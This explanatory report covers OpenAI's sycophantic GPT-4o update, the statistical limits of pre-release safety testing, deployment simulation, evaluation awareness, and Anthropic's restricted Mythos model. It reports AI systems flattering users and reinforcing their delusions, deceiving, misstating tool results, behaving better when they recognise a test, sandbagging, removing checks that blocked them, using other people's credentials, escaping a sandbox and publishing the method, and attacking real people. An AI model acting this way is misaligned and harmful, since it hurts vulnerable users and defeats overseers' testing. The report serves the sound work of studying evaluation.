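OpenAI updates a model by giving it prompts, rating the answers it writes and adjusting it so that highly rated answers become more likely. The ratings come from several reward signals, which measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. The model's behaviour depends heavily on the weight of each signal.

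For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of a user, and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks what the model thinks of a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. At 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64. Suppose the main signal starts with all the weight and three separate changes each take away 15 percentage points. The frank answer still wins after any one or two of the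 changes, but the flattering answer wins after all three, so a team that tested each change separately would find nothing wrong.

### What each check found

The automated tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the tests OpenAI ran before releases measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not part of the release process.

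The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Testers also checked the model's answers about suicide and health. OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress, so a bad result would not directly have stopped a launch. It reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products, so this update, which the company expected to be fairly subtle, probably got little or none. The candidate models did well on the safety tests, but those tests were poorly suited to finding a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them.

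OpenAI then ran A/B tests on a handful of candidate versions, giving each to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of everyone else. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

An A/B test is a kind of pilot, but when Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, it counted wrongly flagged applicants, the harm the city feared. OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and visits, all of which flattery can improve. It had also just trained the model on those ratings, so good ratings were weak evidence of anything else.

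The last check was what staff call a "vibe check", in which experienced employees talk to the model to judge its behaviour. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy because some were more concerned about tone and style. However, employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise users extravagantly, and that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the team raised the problem in chat but never recorded it as a formal test result. If the employees are right, though, the testers had described the fault quite exactly, and OpenAI's "slightly off" understates their warning.

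### Why the favourable numbers won

OpenAI said it had to choose between good test results and the "subjective flags" of a few experts. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The numbers had an advantage over the testers' doubts because they came from many users rather than a small team, and no existing test could measure the testers' impression. They also mattered to the company commercially, since by April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

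OpenAI had some reason to trust the test results over its testers' doubts. Professional testers must often feel that something is slightly off, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many such warnings turned out to be unfounded. A company that stopped for every hunch would release very little. But waiting would have done little harm in this case, because users already had a working model. A few days would probably have been enough to write some prompts that invite flattery and compare the two versions' answers.

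Lawyers had also seen Robodebt's flaw before launch, but officials kept their objection out of the Cabinet papers. At OpenAI, the decision-makers knew about the testers' doubts but gave them too little weight. Getting warnings to the right people was therefore not enough, and the company also needed a rule for cases where expert judgment conflicts with measurements.

### The version that OpenAI restored

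Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman complained that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate users. Many users protested, and the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. The official reason was declining use, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

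So HH's four days were a small part of a longer problem, and a perfect review of HH would have spared users those days but left them with GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not attribute these cases to the April update, and some began before it. Altman had been receiving emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.

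### Why the harm was hard to see in advance

A chatbot's flattery does most of its damage when it confirms a person's every suspicion over weeks, which a test that grades one answer at a time cannot show. OpenAI's safeguards can also "degrade" in long conversations, as the company acknowledged after the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, sued it in August 2025.

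OpenAI and researchers at MIT had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that ChatGPT made them worse, because lonely or troubled people may use it more. The safety researchers proposed reminding people to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company adopted the idea only months later, after learning how badly some users had been affected.

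The harm is also rare, which makes it hard to detect in a small trial. Suppose OpenAI had given the update to 100,000 people, kept another 100,000 on the old version, and counted those who showed signs of psychosis or mania in one week. At the 0.07% rate OpenAI later estimated, it would expect about 70 in each group. If the update raised that by a fifth, to 84, the result would be inconclusive, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. Among 500 million users, the same increase would mean 70,000 more people a week. In any case, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

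Finally, users who are being harmed can appear satisfied. A man who wrongly believes he has made a great discovery will give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms it, and he will return to the chatbot. Other satisfied users do seem to have benefited. A marketer in Arizona told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, and he was distraught when he heard that OpenAI was retiring it.

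The danger was still foreseeable. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the New York Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her warning was reason enough to build a test, although it concerned chatbots in general and a reviewer in April 2025 could not have learned from it that HH was worse than its predecessor.

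### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of trouble in a given week. The last column applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by then.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
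| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so you cannot add them up. The figures do not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because many of the people counted would have been ill or suicidal without it, and OpenAI gave no comparison with people who do not use chatbots. The figures also date from after the switch to GPT-5, so they do not measure GPT-4o's effects.

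The estimates are uncertain. To find such rare conversations, OpenAI has to accept some false positives, like the benefits office in the invented example. Clinicians who rated the model's replies in these conversations agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Some mental health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking. That group is much broader than people in an acute crisis, so the figures do not contradict OpenAI's.

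### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its May account, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

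OpenAI did add a sycophancy test. Its *GPT-5 System Card* lists less sycophancy among the model's main advances, and *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The commentary welcomes the improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery may eventually teach models to flatter more subtly.

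More than three months after admitting that it had not measured flattery, OpenAI released GPT-5 without testing for unhealthy emotional reliance or for how the model responded to signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for both. On the version launched on 15 August, only 51% of the answers on emotional reliance and 27% of those on mental health were acceptable. An update on 3 October raised the scores to 98% and 93%. OpenAI had deliberately built the tests from cases that its models handled badly, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer failures.

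OpenAI has since made both tests part of its standard set. The *GPT-5.6 August Update*, from 2026, still includes mental health tests and adds the first ones designed specifically for users under 18. These documents are good evidence that OpenAI now tests for the problem, but published scores don't show whether it would keep its most important promise and hold back a popular model that scored badly. The commercial pressure has not gone away. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

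### The lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that they knowingly released a dangerous product, marketed it to children and suppressed internal safety warnings. Florida also claims that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week before GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024 to get ahead of Google, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

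On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that it therefore reinforces delusions, gives harmful medical advice and encourages some users to hurt themselves or others. They also accuse the company of misleading users about how well it had tested ChatGPT, and they want penalties and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) summarises the complaints. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, including one in which a mother alleges that her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times over 18 months without any intervention, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026).

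No court has established any of these allegations. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told the eight states that no system is perfect, that the company has introduced protections for younger users, and that it will keep improving them with experts. The company has also denied that its products were connected to a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which Florida is investigating separately.

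It will be hard to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, since the person usually had other troubles. The claims about testing may be easier to settle, because internal messages and test results would show what staff found and who overruled them. It took a royal commission to establish this for Robodebt, and these lawsuits could do the same for OpenAI if they get far enough for the states to demand its records.

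### Reports from users after release

Users noticed the April update's flaw within days, although the company's tests had missed it. Dai and colleagues want a permanent system for collecting such observations, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People who believe an AI system has harmed them or somebody close to them would report it to an administrator, who would look for patterns and act when one became strong enough, for example by withdrawing an update. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outside body.

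The model for this is the American database of suspected vaccine side effects. One report of heart inflammation after a Covid vaccination proves little, because people also get heart inflammation for other reasons. But doctors noticed that such cases seemed common, and analysis of the collected reports later helped to show that the added risk was limited to younger men. Reports about a chatbot could similarly reveal a problem that nobody had thought to test for, or one confined to a particular group.

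Dai and colleagues think OpenAI was lucky that the April problem suited social media. The flattery affected almost everybody and was easy to capture in a funny screenshot. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but OpenAI made no comparable public response. The researchers suspect that individual stories on Reddit were less persuasive than a flood of similar posts on X, though they accept that the delusions were also harder to fix.

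Reports have a serious weakness here, because somebody who believes the chatbot's flattery has no reason to complain. Accepting reports from friends and family, as the researchers propose, would help, but it would miss people who live alone or hide how much they use ChatGPT. Like incident databases, reports are also a poor guide to how common a harm is, and organised groups can flood the system. After the protests over GPT-4o's retirement, users could plausibly file thousands of reports claiming that a safer model had harmed them.

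Somebody also has to act on the reports. A developer can withdraw an update immediately but may prefer to ignore bad news. An outside body has less reason to ignore it but needs publicity or the courts to force a change. In one lawsuit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her former partner's delusions while he stalked her, and that she reported him to OpenAI. The company replied that her report was serious and that it would investigate carefully, but she alleges that she never heard from it again, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. Police arrested him about two months later.

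## How well tests before release predict a model's behaviour afterwards

OpenAI missed the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly because none of its tests measured it. Even when a company tests for the right behaviour, it can be wrong about what a model will do once millions of people use it. The failure may be too rare to turn up in the tests, or users may make requests that the testers never tried. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

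### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 replies, and testers try it on 1,000 typical requests. Each answer has a 99.9% chance of being safe, so the chance that the testers see no dangerous answers is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. With 3,000 requests, that chance falls to about 5%.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p × n exceeds about 3. After n tests without a failure, testers can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. To rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000 replies, they need about 300,000 representative tests with no failures. At that rate, a chatbot that writes a billion replies a week would fail 10,000 times a week.

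Public safety tests are often too small to detect rare failures reliably. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight of them, and the largest had 2,100 questions. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 prompts. A perfect score on it rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 replies on average would get a perfect score 59% of the time.

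Small tests are still useful for common failures. If a model fails either once in 100 replies or once in 200, a run of 520 prompts without a failure is almost 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If it fails either once in 10,000 replies or once in 20,000, the same clean run should barely change your mind about which rate is right, while a single failure would nearly double the odds of the higher one. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 prompts cannot usefully reassure companies about failures rarer than about one in 72,000, and recommends that they rely on other evidence for those.

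### When a red-team result supports a claim about real use

Kaur, who works at the security firm APIsec, argues that a test result with no failures supports a claim about real use only if the testers ran enough tests, the test requests resemble those the model will receive after release, and the model's good behaviour does not depend on how requests are worded.

The number of prompts in a test can overstate how much evidence it provides, because test writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 and the answers within each group have a correlation of only 0.1, the set provides about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, shows a related problem. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and found that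 four prompts had produced something worse than a standard refusal. This gives a failure rate per prompt, but users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the rate per answer from what Anthropic published.

Kaur compared the prompts in two popular test sets with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Amsterdam had a similar problem with Smart Check, whose training cases contained far more suspicious applications than its staff normally saw. For chatbots the mismatch is partly deliberate, because the test sets imitate people with bad intentions, while the 9,089 queries came mostly from ordinary users. Kaur could not check how well the test sets match real attacks because no large public collection of them seems to exist.

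The condition about wording is needed because a model can learn to refuse a phrase without learning to avoid the harm. The past-tense trick worked for this reason, and translating a request or putting it into code can work too. Kaur therefore wants companies to report how much worse a model does on reworded requests and on kinds of attack its developers had not seen.

Expert red-teaming can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts would succeed in 90% of its attempts against a dangerous model and 10% of its attempts against a safe one. A failed attempt is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one, so a single attempt provides strong evidence. If the team would instead succeed in 85% of its attempts against a safe model, a failed attempt is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model. An attempt here means a whole campaign,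 so an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has made one attempt.

Testers can measure their success rate by attacking a model known to have the dangerous ability they are testing for. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. Kaur also reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests.

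### Testing a new model on old conversations

Companies that run a popular chatbot receive many more realistic requests each week than any tester could write. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at OpenAI, describes a way to use these requests to predict a model's safety before release, called deployment simulation.

The researchers took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated auditors searched these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had been tracking. GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, then graded each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies in each category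 became the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compared the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 it tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment, help with violence, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine covered forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model had not.

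The researchers published their hypotheses before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the method and revised the forecasts, but they did not look at the real rates until the day after they filed the new version. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so they are weaker evidence.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI compared deployment simulation with an existing test, a set of difficult prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Nine categories of harmful content over three releases gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7, about as well as tossing a coin. Three of the six errors made with the difficult prompts involved extremist content. No model had failed any of the prompts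 in that category, so the test could not show a change in either direction.

The simulation's 12 out of 13 on large changes slightly overstates how useful it would be in practice, because a company does not know before release which changes will be large. In the other 14 comparisons, where the rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. Overall, the simulation was right in 20 of the 27 comparisons and the difficult prompts in 16. But the simulation was clearly better at detecting large increases, which are what a reviewer most needs to see.

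The team also compared 60 forecast rates with the real ones. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so knowing which ones are common is enough to produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and real rates, and using the previous model's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

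For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than guessing that rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's, by the score that the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66, meaning that a method no better than the guess would do at least this well about two times in three). The simulation was closer than the guess in 11 of the 20 categories. Many rates had hardly changed since GPT-5.2, which favoured the guess. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

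The simulation also beat estimates based on the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected two errors after seeing the results. One correction made the difficult prompts look better, and the other removed an accidental advantage that the simulation had over the no-change guess. To their credit, they published the results from before and after the corrections, both of which made their method look worse.

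These are some of the individual results, in bad replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
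| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation accurately forecast that the rate of misstated tool results would triple, so a reviewer using it would have known this before release. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the forecast rate was 21 times too low.

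Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, including the software used to generate the replies. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly. They say they have since fixed the software difference but have not published a new forecast that shows the improvement.

The forecasting error on emotional reliance is more worrying than the one on calculator hacking, because emotional reliance has hurt people. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was slightly below the previous model's rate, so a reviewer who trusted it would have seen no reason for concern. The real rate was two and a half times the previous model's.

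### What the simulation leaves out

The main results exclude OpenAI's business accounts, companies that build products on its models, the programming tool Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The researchers also had the new model write only one reply per conversation, so they could not observe harms that develop slowly, like those that users of GPT-4o suffered. Early experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

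Programming is difficult to simulate because the model reads files, runs commands and sends requests, which an unreleased model cannot safely do on live systems. The researchers experimented with about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees, using a second model to generate plausible responses to each command. A third model then tried to pick the real session from a pair of real and simulated ones, and at first it chose wrongly only 12% of the time. After the researchers gave the second model a copy of the code, the original session and records of past commands, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. This is promising, but employees at an AI company are not typical customers.

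As Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so testers have to search deliberately for rare catastrophic failures. OpenAI gives automated auditors a lot of computing power to look for bad behaviour. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records. A search like this can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen.

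Old conversations also cannot show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. If a new model is the first that can break into computer networks, conversations with the previous one will contain few requests that would reveal the danger. The four releases in the study were all from the GPT-5 series, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

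OpenAI ran the study on its own models, with its own data and graders. Comparing the forecast with the graders' count after release shows whether the two match, but both would miss any kind of harm that the graders overlook. Because outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same private conversations, OpenAI also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error grew from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. With WildChat, OpenAI could tell which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but not a sound basis for approving a release.

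### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, a clean result shows little about how it will behave after release, and running more tests of the same kind does not help.

There is experimental evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models not to deceive. The rate of covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such thoughts and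 rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that models differ greatly in how much they change their behaviour when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of attempts, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one added sentence, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Models may also respond differently when they work out for themselves that they are in a test.

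Models can easily recognise most tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from a deployment simulation. During tests for scheming, the model wrote in 27% of cases that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.02% in real use.

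Newer models are more alert to the possibility that they are being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's findings of December 2026, says that in 96% of runs in a test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2, a sister model of Fable 5.2, considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

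Suppose testers ran 300,000 tests without a failure, but the model considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of them. Only the other 12,000 tests would show how it behaves when it does not consider this. By the rule of three, those 12,000 rule out only failure rates above one in 4,000, while all 300,000 would rule out rates above one in 100,000. This is the pessimistic reading, because a model can consider that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would.

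Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. An automated investigator examined the model's internal activity during behavioural tests, and a judge decided whether this awareness had shaped a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because without that information a reader cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

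Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, Infobae reports. The models said they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs, but some misjudged the test's purpose. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings respected them 61% of the time, compared with only 23% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The size of the gap between tests and real sessions is uncertain because the study covered only six models and matched the two roughly.

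Realistic tests are the obvious remedy, and deployment simulation is the best example so far. But OpenAI warns that each generation of models is better at spotting artificial details, and that a model may recognise a test even when it replays a real conversation, if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers. The 5.1% figure comes from GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, and may not hold for later models.

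It is also becoming harder to tell whether a model has detected that it is being tested. Researchers often rely on the model's written reasoning for this. In the UK institute's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

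In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. During a security test by the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often used invalid reasoning to argue that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

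In capability evaluations, by contrast, the worry is that a model could recognise the test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic acknowledges a model might do this on human instructions or by its own choice, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to attract less monitoring. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore much better evidence than a test that finds none.

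## Claude Mythos: a dangerous ability found before release, and the government testing that followed

In spring 2026, Anthropic found in testing that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. It gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix their code before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it did not make generally available.

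### What the tests found

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

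The standard tests had become too easy to measure this ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved all 35 hacking puzzles from a public collection in each of ten attempts, so the collection could not have distinguished it from a better model. On 1,507 tasks that involved reproducing known flaws in real software, it scored 0.83, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.67.

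The larger change was in exploitation, turning a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic gave its models a set of crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to build attacks. In earlier work Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. However, the test left out some of the defences a real browser has, including its sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain an attack. Almost every successful attempt also used the same two flaws, which the browser's developers had already repaired. Without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors.

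Outside testers reached a similar view. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete their simulated attack on a company network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulation of industrial control systems and could not find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results apply to small, poorly protected networks. These results probably understate the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

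In one test, Anthropic staff told an early version of the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Withholding a model from customers does not protect anyone from what the model does during testing, which is when that summer's breaches happened.

### Who got the model

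Anthropic's rules did not require it to hold the model back. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy ties precautions to the risk of catastrophe, which the company judged to be low. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision to restrict access did not stem from the policy. OpenAI's managers had released the flattering GPT-4o update when the formal tests looked good. Anthropic's managers were more cautious than their formal process required, but another company with the same policy could have released the model.

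The first partners were 11 organisations, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse but did not block any, because defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

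In June 2026 Anthropic released the next version in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners. Anthropic still separates the current versions this way, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes, and the security programme has had three levels of access since October. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

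Anthropic kept models of this class entirely away from the public for nine weeks. Since then, the protection has depended on how well the classifiers work, as it does for Anthropic's other models. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6% on one hacking test, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1.

### Whether this prevented harm

All four steps from review to prevention succeeded, as they had in Amsterdam. Stopping Smart Check ended that model's wrong flags, but withholding Mythos only delays the danger, because other developers will build models with the same skills. The benefit depends on how many flaws people repair before then.

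Suppose Mythos found 2,000 serious flaws, and 12 weeks later anyone could use a rival model to find the same ones. If maintainers repair 100 flaws a week, 800 are still unrepaired when attackers can find them. If they repair 20 a week, 1,760 are, and the delay has achieved little. Even a repaired flaw remains dangerous on any computer whose owner has not installed the update.

Anthropic reported that maintainers had repaired the flaws it described in detail. For many others that were still unrepaired, it published only a cryptographic hash, a code that lets the company prove later that it knew about a flaw without revealing it now. The announcement does not give the total number of repairs, though Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Without that total, the thousands of discoveries are better evidence of the danger than of the benefit.

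It is also unclear how long the head start lasted. On 7 May, a month after the announcement, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security teams, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026), an article on the AI-written news site Machine Herald. In late June, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found the beginnings of an attack on Firefox and Chrome but had not produced a working one (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI therefore seems to have been somewhat behind after 11 weeks, although the two companies' browser tests may not be comparable. By November, Anthropic's product page listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on the hacking test mentioned above, about level with Mythos 5.1. This comparison is also rough, because each company used its own set of tasks.

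The head start was probably a few months, which gave the largest software makers time to repair at least some dangerous flaws. Nobody knows how many attacks this prevented, because even without it, criminals might have been slow to use the model, or Anthropic's classifiers might have stopped most of them from the beginning.

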